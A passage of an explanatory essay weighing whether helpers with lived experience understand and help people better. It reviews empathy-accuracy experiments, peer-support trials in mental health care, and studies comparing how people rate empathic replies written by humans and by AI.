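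Sighted and visually impaired listeners were just as moved by narrators from the other group as by narrators from their own, and overall they understood them about as well. Across more than 2,000 answers, how familiar listeners found the situation barely correlated with whether they answered correctly. But visually impaired listeners did clearly worse than sighted ones on neutral stories told by sighted narrators. Landmann and colleagues think this is because the neutral stories were often about particular jobs, hobbies and routines, while the sad ones were about loss, rejection and illness, which most people know something about.

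If that explanation is right, the nurse would have the advantage when the woman talks about grief, and the widower would have it when she talks about how a carer's day works. But actors performed the stories and the researchers decided which answers were correct, so the study measured how well people follow a story more than how well they read a particular person.

### Whether autistic people understand each other better

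Clinicians have usually described autism as involving a lack of social skill. In 2012 Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, and called this the "double empathy problem". If he is right, autistic people should communicate well among themselves, and one could argue that an autistic person needs an autistic helper.

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested this with a version of the game of telephone. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, and each person retold it to the next. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people.

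On average, people in the autistic chains passed on 13.0 of the story's 30 details, compared with 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport with their neighbours, though the evidence for this was stronger when they were compared with the non-autistic chains than with the autistic ones.

The low score for mixed chains depended on only three chains, all starting with a non-autistic person. Nobody can pass on a detail they never heard, so one forgetful person near the start lowers the score of everyone after them. The first people in the mixed chains did remember less. Crompton and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a difference, but a larger study was needed.

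Catherine Crompton and colleagues published a larger study in 2025. Salvesen Mindroom's *Communication between autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) says they recruited 54 groups of six in Scotland, England and the United States, with 18 autistic, 18 non-autistic and 18 mixed groups. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* puts the number of people tested at 311. Autistic groups again did as well as non-autistic ones, but this time the mixed groups did too. Salvesen Mindroom attributes the change to a sample that was more varied in age, nationality and gender. The earlier difference may also have been partly due to chance in three chains. Either way, the larger study deserves more weight.

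Autistic people still had better rapport with autistic partners, and non-autistic people with non-autistic ones, even though they passed on the story equally well to both. Similarly, Hodges and colleagues had found that, among the new mothers, shared experience affected how the encounter felt but not how accurate anyone was. The researchers also told two-thirds of the groups whether their partners were autistic, and Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that people who knew had better rapport than those who didn't. According to Salvesen Mindroom, this was true of all the groups, so being open about a difference may help people get on even when they don't share it.

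Retelling a story about a bear is very different from understanding someone's distress, and Crompton and colleagues deliberately left social content out of the story. They also cite studies in which autistic people were better than non-autistic people at detecting autistic people's intentions, and in which non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's faces. An autistic person looking for help could therefore still have reason to expect an autistic helper to understand them better.

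### Less patience with people who fail to cope

Hodges and colleagues found that experience increases concern, and other researchers mostly agree. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) describes earlier studies in which people who had acne as teenagers felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and people who were abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. But Ruttan and colleagues suspected that this sympathy would not extend to people who fail to cope.

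Having lived through an ordeal could make someone less sympathetic to a person who is struggling with it, for two reasons. People tend to underestimate the force of a strong feeling once it has passed, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. People who have come through an ordeal also know that it can be done. Together, these could lead someone to think, "I managed, so why can't you?"

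The table shows average ratings from four of their studies. Higher numbers mean a kinder judgement.

| Who participants judged | Measure | Never went through it | Going through it now | Came through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who backed out of a plunge into icy water | Compassion, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | – | 3.5 |
| An employee too tired to finish a memory test | Competence, 0 to 100 | 47 | 54 | 42 |
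| An unemployed man who started selling drugs | Compassion, 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| A bullied student who turned violent | Compassion, 1 to 7 | 5.4 | – | 4.9 |
| A bullied student who kept enduring it | Compassion, 1 to 7 | 5.7 | – | 6.0 |

The memory test is the most informative of these, because the researchers decided at random who would take it and when. The test was 20 minutes of memorising nine-digit numbers. Of the 135 students, some answered the questions about the employee straight after the test, some answered them a week later, and some didn't take the test at all. The students who were still tired were the kindest to the employee, and those who had a week to recover were the harshest. Both groups knew equally well what the test involved, so the harsher judgements did not come from having learned that it was easy.

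In the study of unemployment, people who had found work again also rated unemployment as easier to overcome than the other groups did, which helped explain why they felt less compassion. In the study of bullying, former victims were harsher than other people towards the student when bullying had driven him or her to violence, but not when the cause was grief, so they had not simply become tougher on everyone.

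When the bullied student kept going, former victims felt slightly more compassion for him than other people did, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their overall evaluation of him was clearly more positive. So the widower may be especially warm towards the woman as long as she copes roughly as he did.

Most people don't expect the harsher judgements. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people whether the violent student, if he wanted a lenient punishment, should go to a teacher who had overcome bullying or to one who had never faced it. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome it.

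This finding should be applied cautiously, because the participants were judging strangers in short written stories, and two of those strangers had broken the law or hurt people. A carer who cries on the phone has not failed in any comparable sense. The finding seems more relevant to a woman who has cancelled the care home place three times, or who has hit her husband. The widower might find either hard to forgive because he remembers being exhausted and not doing it, but no longer remembers very well how the exhaustion felt.

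The results also suggest that how long ago a helper went through something may matter. A carer who is still in the middle of it may be more forgiving than one who is years past it, but will probably have less energy for anyone else. Most peer support workers have come through the experience they draw on, which puts them in the group that Ruttan and colleagues found harshest. But unlike the participants in these studies, they have chosen to help people who are struggling.

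### How much weight to give your own past

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate why the same kind of experience might help one helper and mislead another.

Suppose the woman's guilt has a true level on a scale from 0 to 10, and the widower is trying to estimate it. He has two clues, which are how guilty he felt himself and what she says. He combines them like this:

estimate = *w* × (guess from his own past) + (1 − *w*) × (what she says)

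Here *w* is the weight he gives his own past, from 0 (he only listens) to 1 (he only remembers). Let *d* be the typical error of a guess from his past, which is large if the two of them differ a lot. Let *s* be the typical error of what he learns by listening, since she may play down her guilt or he may mishear her. If the two errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, his mean squared error is:

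*w*²*d*² + (1 − *w*)²*s*²

The table gives this error with *s* = 1, for a widower who differs a lot from the woman (*d* = 2) and for one who is very similar to her (*d* = 0.5).

| Weight on his own past (*w*) | Error if he differs from her (*d* = 2) | Error if he is like her (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
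| 1 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

The widower who is like her does best by giving his own past a weight of 0.8, which cuts his error from 1 to 0.2. Even the widower who differs from her gains a little by giving his past a weight of 0.2. Above 0.4, he would do better to only listen, and at 0.6 his error is 1.6. In general, the best weight is *s*² / (*d*² + *s*²), and a helper who uses more than twice that weight does worse than one who only listens.

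So lived experience can contain useful information and still make a helper less accurate if he relies on it too much. Many participants in the experiments by Israelashvili and colleagues had only loosely similar experiences, which would mean a large *d*. Some of the volunteers studied by Gerace and colleagues may have mistaken ease for accuracy, and a helper who does that will set *w* too high.

Experience could also make him a worse listener. If his memories distract him enough to raise *s* from 1 to 1.5, then with *d* = 2 even the best possible weight leaves an error of 1.44, compared with 1 for an undistracted listener with no relevant experience. The viewers who forgot parts of the story in the experiment by Kang and colleagues may have had this problem. His errors in listening and in judging from his own experience would then probably not be independent, because a man who hears his own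 story in hers will make the same mistake in both.

The nurse can start from what other families have told her. Suppose carers' guilt varies around an average, and the widower is no more like the woman than any other carer is. His own case is then a poorer guide than the average, because his distance from the average adds to the woman's. If his typical error is 2, a nurse who knew the average exactly would have a typical error of about 1.4. If they both listened to the woman equally well and gave the best weights to what they heard and their starting estimates, the nurse's squared error would be 0.67 and the widower's 0.8. He can be more accurate than the nurse only if he resembles the woman more than most carers do, or if the nurse is wrong about the average.

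Experience also matters less when the other person can explain more. If the widower asks good questions and halves *s* to 0.5, the best weight on his own past with *d* = 2 falls to about 0.06. If the person can explain very little and *s* is 3, the best weight rises to about 0.7. The patients who could not feel pain fit this pattern, since they did well when they could see a face and badly when they had only the injury to go on.

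The widower can learn something about how large *d* is by asking the woman how she feels before he tells her how he felt, which he can't do by remembering his own experience more carefully. If he expected guilt about the promise and she talks mainly about being afraid to live alone, he has learned that his past is a poor guide to how she feels.

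## Whether helpers with lived experience get better results

How well a helper understands someone doesn't always determine how much they help. Only a trial could show whether people in the woman's position are better off a year later with a helper like the widower or one like the nurse. The most similar trials come from mental health services, many of which now employ peer support workers who have been mentally ill themselves.

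### What peer support workers do

Peer support workers do a wide range of jobs. *The effectiveness of one-to-one peer support in mental health services* (White, Foster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 randomised trials of peer support workers helping one patient at a time. Some were case managers, who coordinate a patient's care and connect them with other services. Others coached people with bipolar disorder online, went through a recovery workbook with patients who had recently had a crisis, or helped people find company and support near home.

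Peer support workers might help by showing that recovery is possible, which may give a patient hope. They know practical things that professionals may not, such as what the first week out of hospital is like. Patients may trust them sooner and tell them more. Someone who is ashamed of a diagnosis may feel less ashamed after meeting a person who has the same one and talks about it openly.

There is some evidence that peer support groups reduce people's shame about their own mental illness. In *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, Cooper, Saunders and colleagues (2024) examined 35 earlier reviews for England's Mental Health Policy Research Unit. One of those reviews pooled seven studies of peer support groups and found that this shame fell by about a third of a standard deviation. But all the members of these groups have been ill,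 so they may have benefited as much from each other as from the peer support worker.

### What each kind of trial can show

Most trials compare patients who get usual care plus a peer support worker with patients who get usual care alone. If the first group does better, the extra help was useful, but the helper's own experience of illness may not have been the reason. An hour a week with a second nurse, or with a kind neighbour who had never been ill, might have helped just as much.

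To test lived experience itself, researchers must give the same job to people who have it and people who don't, then compare how their patients do. Such trials are much rarer than trials that add peer support to other care. White and colleagues reviewed 15 trials that added peer support and only four that put peer support workers in a role that other mental health workers also filled.

Trials commonly test adding peer support workers to existing staff, and services deciding whether to do this can learn a lot from them. The woman choosing between the widower and the nurse needs a trial that compares helpers who have lived the experience with helpers who haven't, and such trials are rare.

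### Adding peer support to usual care

The table shows pooled results from two reviews. The middle column is from White and colleagues, who covered only one-to-one support and included the four same-job trials where those trials had usable data. The last column is from *The effectiveness of peer support for individuals with mental illness* (Smit, Miguel and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 28 trials of one-to-one and group support with 4,152 participants.

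Each number is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A positive number means the group with peer support did better. A difference of 0.2 means that the average person with peer support did better than about 58% of the people without it.

| Outcome | One-to-one support only | One-to-one and group support |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.21) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
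| Days in hospital | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.34) | – |
| General or social functioning | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.35) | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
| Quality of life | 0.08 (−0.11 to 0.26) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.19) |
| Personal recovery | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.42) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.27) |
| Empowerment | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.42) | No significant effect |
| Hope | – | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.22) |

"Personal recovery" here means how far people feel they have a purpose and some control over their lives, even if they still hear voices or feel low. Smit and colleagues include hope and empowerment in it.

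Smit and colleagues found a small improvement in symptoms, and White and colleagues found none. These results may be compatible, because White and colleagues had only six trials with usable data on symptoms, against 22 for Smit and colleagues, and their confidence interval just about includes the improvement that the larger review found. Nine of the trials in the larger review compared peer support with a waiting list, though, and people still waiting for help may do worse than people getting another kind of help. So peer support may improve symptoms slightly, but any improvement seems to fade, since Smit and colleagues no longer found one after a year or more.

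Both reviews found small gains in how people feel about their own recovery. These gains are hard to interpret because the patients knew whether they had a peer support worker and rated their own hope and empowerment. Someone who likes her peer support worker may give more hopeful answers out of gratitude. But hope is a feeling, so there may be no way to measure it without asking the person.

Trial quality is another problem. Smit and colleagues judged 21 of the 30 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. Oddly, the three trials at low risk showed the largest effect on symptoms, about half a standard deviation, but three trials are too few to support a firm conclusion.

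### Two large trials

Two more recent trials are bigger than nearly all the earlier ones. Gillard, Bremner and colleagues (2022), in *Peer support for discharge from inpatient mental health care*, report a trial known as ENRICH, with 590 patients who were about to leave psychiatric wards in England. All of them had been in hospital at least once before in the previous two years. Half got the usual follow-up from community services. The other half also got a peer support worker, who was supposed to:

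1. meet them at least once on the ward
2. meet them every week for ten weeks after they went home
3. meet them every two weeks for another six weeks

Within a year, 47% of the patients with a peer support worker were back in hospital, compared with 50% of those without one. The risk ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.14), so a reduction of more than about a fifth is unlikely. This is better evidence on hospital admission than the earlier trials provided. White and colleagues had found a risk ratio of 0.86 (0.66 to 1.13) from five trials with 497 people. Cooper and colleagues mistakenly list that earlier result as a significant reduction, though its interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

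ENRICH is much less informative about hope. The researchers found no clear difference in hope, symptoms or quality of life after four months, but could interview only 52% of the patients. They did not measure empowerment or self-rated recovery, the outcomes that White and colleagues had found to improve.

Many patients also saw little of their peer support workers. Only 62% of those with contact records met theirs at least twice, including once after going home. Gillard and colleagues estimate that for patients who would take up the offer, peer support cut the risk of readmission by 12%, with an interval from 1% to 24%. That is encouraging, but the estimate depends on a statistical model and is strangely more precise than the comparison of the whole groups. If peer support affects only the people who take it up, limiting the estimate to them should normally make it less precise.

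Black patients with a peer support worker had much lower odds of readmission than Black patients without one (odds ratio 0.40), while other patients showed no benefit. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but it was one of four and involved a fairly small group, so the result could easily be due to chance and is worth testing again.

*Effectiveness of peer support for people with severe mental health conditions* (Puschner, Nakku and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results from UPSIDES, a trial with 615 participants at six sites in Germany, Uganda, Tanzania, Israel and India. The comparison group went on a waiting list and kept their usual treatment. Those who got peer support had about seven sessions on average, mostly one-to-one, except in Israel, where they met in groups.

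The main outcome, social inclusion, covers things like feeling accepted and having people to see. It improved slightly more with peer support, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Puschner and colleagues still describe peer support as improving social inclusion, because two of the three parts of the scale improved significantly. Calling this result suggestive would be safer.

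Peer support improved hope and empowerment. After eight months, average hope had risen from 43.3 to 46.9 in the peer support group and from 43.2 to 44.1 in the comparison group. The groups then differed in hope by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, and in empowerment by about the same amount. Peer support made no clear difference to people's stage of recovery or to the researchers' ratings of their health and social functioning.

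Puschner and colleagues suggest why hope improved in their trial, UPSIDES, but not in ENRICH. Sharing lived experience and building a relationship were central to the support in UPSIDES, while the peer support workers in ENRICH mainly helped patients find support elsewhere. If this explanation is right, it is some evidence that the lived experience itself contributed to the improvement. But the trials also measured hope on different scales, after different lengths of time and mostly in different countries, so the comparison is weak evidence.

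### What the other reviews add

Cooper and colleagues rated 34 of their 35 reviews as low or critically low in quality. Five of the seven reviews that pooled data on self-rated recovery found an improvement. But the one high-quality review, which covered schizophrenia and similar illnesses, found no effect on recovery or hope. The gains in the table are probably real for some patients, but the evidence is too weak for much confidence.

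The largest believable effects are for depression during pregnancy or in the year after birth. Two reviews found improvements of 0.37 and 0.39 standard deviations. In seven depression trials, mostly with pregnant women or new mothers, Smit and colleagues found a much less certain improvement of 0.19, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.58. The trials varied a lot, which may explain why the reviews differ.

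Trials with patients' relatives come closest to the woman's situation. Cooper and colleagues report a review in which peer support lowered the burden on families of people with severe mental illness by 1.75 standard deviations. A worn-out carer can learn practically nothing from this very large estimate, because it comes from only two studies with wildly different results, and the interval runs from a reduction of 3.63 to an increase of 0.12. Cooper and colleagues also left out patients whose main diagnosis was dementia.

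### Peers and professionals in the same job

*Involving adults who use mental health services as providers*, a 2013 Cochrane review by Pitt and colleagues, includes five trials in which current or former patients did the same job as professional staff. The trials had 581 participants in total. The job was case management in four trials and leading group therapy in the fifth.

The review by Pitt and colleagues found no significant differences between the patients of the two kinds of helper in quality of life, symptoms, satisfaction, hospital admissions or dropout rates. Patients with peer helpers used crisis and emergency services slightly less, by about a third of a standard deviation. But White and colleagues note that Pitt and colleagues doubted this result, because patients may have misremembered their visits and some trials may have reported only the favourable figures.

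The peer helpers also spent more time face to face with patients and less time in the office, on the phone, or with patients' friends and relatives. This makes it harder to say what caused any difference in results. If patients had fewer crises, it may have been because somebody saw them more often, which a professional with less paperwork could also have done. But people who have been patients themselves may be more inclined to go and see patients, in which case the extra time is itself an effect of lived experience.

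A finding of no significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. The Cochrane review's comparison of symptoms covered only 197 people, and the confidence interval ran from 0.52 standard deviations in one direction to 0.05 in the other. A trial needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about what peer support seems to achieve when services add it to usual care. These trials could therefore have missed a benefit, or a harm, as large as any in the table above.

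White and colleagues found four trials that compared peers with other workers in the same job, some of which also appear in the Cochrane review. In the most informative, an American trial, 96 people at risk of going into hospital got either case managers who had used mental health services or the usual case managers. After two years, patients of the usual case managers had slightly fewer symptoms and slightly more support from other people, but both differences could have been due to chance. A Canadian trial came closer to isolating the effect of lived experience because both groups got the same kind of help with managing an illness, one from a peer and the other from a non-peer mental health worker. However, it had only 21 participants.

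None of the four trials provided data on recovery or empowerment, and White and colleagues had too little data on hope to pool results from any kind of trial. These are the outcomes that improve most consistently when services add peer support, so the comparison can't show whether lived experience is responsible for those improvements.

Patients' ratings of the relationship are a partial exception. White and colleagues pooled three trials in which patients rated how well they worked with a helper, who in two of the trials was either a peer or a professional doing the same job. The ratings favoured peer support by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.51. One would expect an advantage in these ratings if shared experience mainly affects how people receive help. A slightly larger set of trials could confirm the advantage or show that there isn't one.

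### What a tie would mean

Even if bigger trials also found that peers and professionals get the same results, that wouldn't show that lived experience makes no difference, because the two groups differ in both training and experience (see the table). Professionals usually train for years, while the peer support workers in ENRICH had eight six-hour sessions.

| | A few weeks of training | Years of training |
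|---|---|---|
| Has had the illness | Peer support worker | Nurse or therapist who has recovered from it |
| Has not had the illness | Trained volunteer | Most nurses and therapists |

Same-job trials compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. If training and experience simply add up, then:

peers' results − professionals' results = (value of lived experience) − (value of the extra training)

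A tie between helpers with lived experience and trained professionals means that experience and training are equally useful, but both could be very useful or make no difference. Lived experience might make up for years of training, which would be remarkable. Or neither might matter much to case management, and any sensible person who turns up and makes the phone calls will do. Experience and training could even both be disadvantages.

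Equal results for peers and professionals would still count against the strong claim that competent care requires lived experience. If the claim were true, professionals without that experience should do clearly worse than peers. Training might make up for the lack, but then lived experience isn't required. The existing trials give some reason to reject the strong claim for case management, since the professionals' patients did not do dramatically worse on anything the trials measured. It is less clear whether this applies to sitting with someone the night after her husband has moved out, because case managers spend much of the day on appointments, benefits and housing.

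To find the value of lived experience, researchers would have to compare helpers within one column of the table. They could give volunteers who have never been ill the same few weeks of training as peer support workers, then give both groups the same patients and the same amount of time. Or they could compare qualified therapists who have and haven't had the problem they treat. Addiction services would suit this comparison because some counsellors are in recovery and work alongside colleagues who are not. Researchers would need to assign clients to counsellors at random, since people who ask for a counsellor in recovery may differ from those who don't.

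It would also matter whether the counsellors in recovery told their clients about their past. If they got better results without mentioning it, their experience would be improving the help itself. If they got better results only when they mentioned it, the benefit would lie in how clients received the help.

### Peer support and therapy for depression

*Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being*, a review of reviews, describes a meta-analysis of peer support for depression. In seven trials with 869 people, peer support reduced depressive symptoms by 0.59 standard deviations more than usual care did. In seven trials that compared it with group cognitive behavioural therapy, a professional treatment in which a group learns to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the difference was only 0.10 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

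This is a good result for peer support, because cognitive behavioural therapy is a standard treatment. But the helpers differed in what they did as well as in their pasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lived experience. A peer support group may help because its members get out of the house once a week and talk to people who don't find them tiresome. The leader's own depression may or may not add to this.

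Smit and colleagues found only three trials that compared peer support with clinician-led treatment, and thought this too few to combine their results. In one trial, depression fell both in pregnant women who joined a peer support group and in those who had group interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on people's relationships. Depression often lifts with time, so both groups might have improved somewhat without any help.

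### Unclear roles

Some supporters of peer support think that the trials understate what lived experience can do, because services don't let peer support workers use it. Cooper and colleagues report that peer support workers are often unsure what their job is, and that some coworkers view them negatively. White and colleagues suggest that peers who do the same work as other staff may have little chance to work in their own way. If a hospital hires someone for her experience of psychosis but has her book appointments all day, a trial will measure little of what that experience could add.

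The complaint is plausible, and *Implementing peer support into practice in mental health services* raises the possibility that some ENRICH sites put peer support into practice badly. But the same complaint could be used to excuse any disappointing result. White and colleagues made a rough check by grouping trials by whether they reported special training for peer support workers, supervision, and a clear account of how the support was meant to work. Trials that reported more of these did not get better results for symptoms. The only trial that clearly improved participants' support from other people reported few of them.

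That improvement is less impressive than it seems, because the new people in patients' lives were mainly peer support workers and other staff. The patients' contact with friends and relatives had not increased. The extra contact may still matter to a lonely person, but it will probably end when the service does.

### What it costs, and what it asks of the helper

A service might prefer peers who get the same results as professionals for less money, even if lived experience adds nothing. The evidence on cost is thin. Cooper and colleagues found three reviews which suggested that peer support is cheap and saves money. However, in an English pilot trial with 46 patients, care cost £2,154 per patient with peer support and £1,922 without it, according to *Interventions to improve discharge from acute adult mental health inpatient care*. Adding a peer worker to a service costs money, so any saving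 has to come from fewer admissions, which ENRICH did not find. Where peers replace professionals, part of any saving may come from low pay, which is one of the complaints that Cooper and colleagues report.

Peer support does not seem dangerous for patients, although none of the trials in the Cochrane review reported on harm to them. In ENRICH, there were 34 serious adverse events with peer support and 33 without it. The researchers linked one of the 34, an incident of self-harm, to the support.

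Researchers know less about the effects on the helpers. Kido and Kayama (2017), in *Consumer providers' experiences of recovery and concerns*, interviewed nine peer support workers in Japanese outreach teams. The workers felt that looking after others was helping them recover, but worried that they did not know enough to do the job. Nine people who agreed to an interview may not be typical, and anyone who had become ill again and left might have answered differently. The Cochrane review called for trials to record whether peer support workers have to go back into treatment. Puschner and colleagues plan to study how these workers are affected by repeatedly disclosing their illness in places where people look down on it.

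This could affect patients too, because a peer support worker who becomes ill or gives up has to hand them over to someone else, and a patient who drew hope from her recovery may lose some of it. The widower would face a milder version of the same risk if he spent every Thursday evening with a different carer. Telling the story of his wife's move might get easier with practice, or he might be unable to stop thinking about it.

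## How people rate support from AI

Trials of peer support can't easily separate the effect of lived experience from that of training, because peers and professionals usually differ in both. A language model allows a different kind of test because it can write to someone who has just lost a parent, given birth or learned that she has cancer, though it has never experienced any of these things. If finding the right words required the experience, readers should find the model's words worse.

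Researchers have used three main designs, which answer different questions.

| What people get | What differs | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replies by humans and by an AI, with the source hidden | The words | Whether AI-written replies seem more or less empathic |
| The same reply, labelled as coming from a human or an AI | The label | Whether beliefs about the source change how empathic a reply seems |
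| A choice between a human and an AI | Anything the person cares about | Whom people want to hear from |

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds two opposing effects. People rate AI-written support as more empathic than human-written support (the AI advantage), but they rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it (the AI penalty). The review also finds that people still tend to prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

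All these ratings measure perceived empathy, so a reply can score highly and still misjudge what the reader feels.

### Different words, with the source hidden

According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the most common design in the 23 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed uses short descriptions of people who need support. Humans and an AI write replies, and other people rate the replies.

Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, wrote ten such descriptions, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. They collected replies from three sources:

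- five members of the public, chosen from ten because their replies were the most compassionate
- five volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto
- GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times

In the first experiment, 54 people rated replies from the AI and from the chosen members of the public, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI averaged 4.08 for compassion and the humans 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The AI led by 0.85 points for bad experiences and 0.32 for good ones. In a later experiment, again with the source hidden, it led the crisis volunteers by 0.83 points.

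This was an imperfect test of the crisis volunteers, who normally help people over the phone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask what happened next. In this study they wrote to people who didn't exist. Length may also affect ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which health professionals found a chatbot's answers to medical questions more empathic than doctors' answers, but the chatbot's answers were significantly longer. Doctors answering strangers on Reddit between appointments may not have had time to write long, kind replies.

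The raters were also outsiders, so they were judging how a reply would sound to somebody else. But results have been similar when people received the replies themselves. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with and gave them a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions.

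The size of the advantage varies between studies. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a recent meta-analysis that estimated it at 0.55 standard deviations for short empathic replies, which means the average AI reply scores higher than about 71% of human ones.

These studies are fairly good evidence that a writer doesn't need lived experience to produce a short message that people find empathic. They are much weaker evidence about how the widower would compare with a language model, because they did not choose their human writers for having lived through the situations they wrote about. The crisis volunteers, like the nurse, had training. A man who moved his own wife into care might have written something better than any of them, or he might have written mostly about himself.

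### An average of many people's kindness

Mark Thornton, the Dartmouth psychologist who compares AI empathy to a placebo, thinks the AI advantage has a fairly ordinary cause. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, he likens it to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of an average of many people's guesses to beat most of the individual guesses. In the usual example, hundreds of people guessed an animal's weight at a livestock fair in 1906, and the statistician Francis Galton found that their average was very close to the actual weight.

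Averages do well because people make different mistakes. Suppose that every guess contains the same shared error *b*, plus an individual error of typical size *σ* that is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of an average of *n* guesses is then:

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

If *b* is 1 and *σ* is 3, a single guess has a squared error of 10, while an average of 100 guesses has one of 1.09, because averaging removes nearly all the individual error but none of the shared error.

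Something similar could happen with letters to a grieving friend. One writer offers advice too soon, another brings up his own divorce, and a third is tired and sounds brisk. A message built from what most such letters have in common would avoid all three mistakes, but it would repeat any mistake that most people make. If people routinely tell carers that they are amazing, a model will probably do so too, even to a carer who is sick of hearing it.

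The comparison is loose, since nobody can average letters the way Galton averaged weights. A language model predicts likely next words from the words so far, so it produces different sentences for a message about dementia than for one about losing a job. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which favours replies that people like, whether or not those replies are typical. Part of the AI advantage may come from this training.

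Still, if Thornton's explanation is right, AI may write well partly because it draws on other people's lived experience. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological Science. Some of the people whose writing went into that synthesis had nursed a dying husband or lost a child, and had written about what others said to them afterwards.

A model draws on the lived experience of the people whose writing it was trained on, much as a nurse draws on a family's experience when she avoids a remark because they once told her it hurt. Both can pass on what other people learned and pick up some of their tact. But neither has lived through an experience just by learning about it from others, so "I felt that too" is false when the model writes it, even if many of the people it learned from could have written it truthfully.

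Averaging may also lose some of what people know from experience. Very few people who write comforting messages have had a mother who found a way around a disconnected stove, so a typical message will not mention it. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that AI replies tended to turn particular events into general statements. Readers who rate a reply for empathy may not notice that such a detail is missing.

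Researchers could measure how much a model relies on first-hand accounts of bereavement by training two versions, one without any text in which people describe their own bereavements, and asking bereaved people to rate messages from both. If the two did equally well, general knowledge of how people comfort each other would be enough to write a good message. This would be expensive, and removing every first-hand account would be hard because people write about grief everywhere, including in blogs on other subjects, such as cookery.

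### The same words under two labels

Yin and colleagues also mislabelled some of the replies to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. People felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of the results, this penalty cancelled out the advantage of the AI's words, so people with honestly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and by the AI.

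The largest set of experiments on labels is by Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, who ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies that they compared. In the first study, the researchers told each participant that they had paired them with either an AI or another participant. The participant then:

1. described a recent emotional experience
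2. waited 60 seconds while the supposed partner wrote a reply
3. read the reply and rated how empathic it was

People who thought a human had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations higher than people who thought an AI had, so the average rating under the human label was higher than about 63% of ratings under the AI label. On a separate measure of warmth, uplift and trust between the two sides, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations.

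*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral student's class project, repeated the study with a different model and 272 people. It found differences of 0.47 and 0.37. The average empathy rating was above 8 out of 10 with either label, so the AI label lowered a high score without making people dislike the reply.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that Rubin and colleagues also instructed the AI to emphasise one of three components of empathy in its replies: understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person and wanting to help. People rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but rated replies that emphasised sharing or caring higher if they thought a human had written them. Zhao's replication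 found a similar pattern in people's ratings of the three components, although the first study by Rubin and colleagues had not.

This pattern makes sense if readers treat a reply as evidence about its writer. A reply can show understanding by correctly describing the woman as angry with her brother as well as sad. She can check that against what she feels, so it doesn't matter much who wrote it. But "my heart aches for you" and "I moved my wife into care too" are claims about the writer, and she has to decide whether to believe them. So labels might matter at least as much for claims of lived experience, which Rubin and colleagues did not test, as for claims of shared feeling.

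The penalty can also affect humans who get help with their writing. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the more people suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. Zhao found no clear sign of this correlation, and it might arise because people who dislike a reply start to suspect an AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) avoided that problem in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by assigning the labels themselves. Participants rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human", and 0.26 less when it was labelled "human + AI". A widower who has a chatbot tidy up his letter may therefore seem less empathic to its reader.

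### When the penalty shrinks

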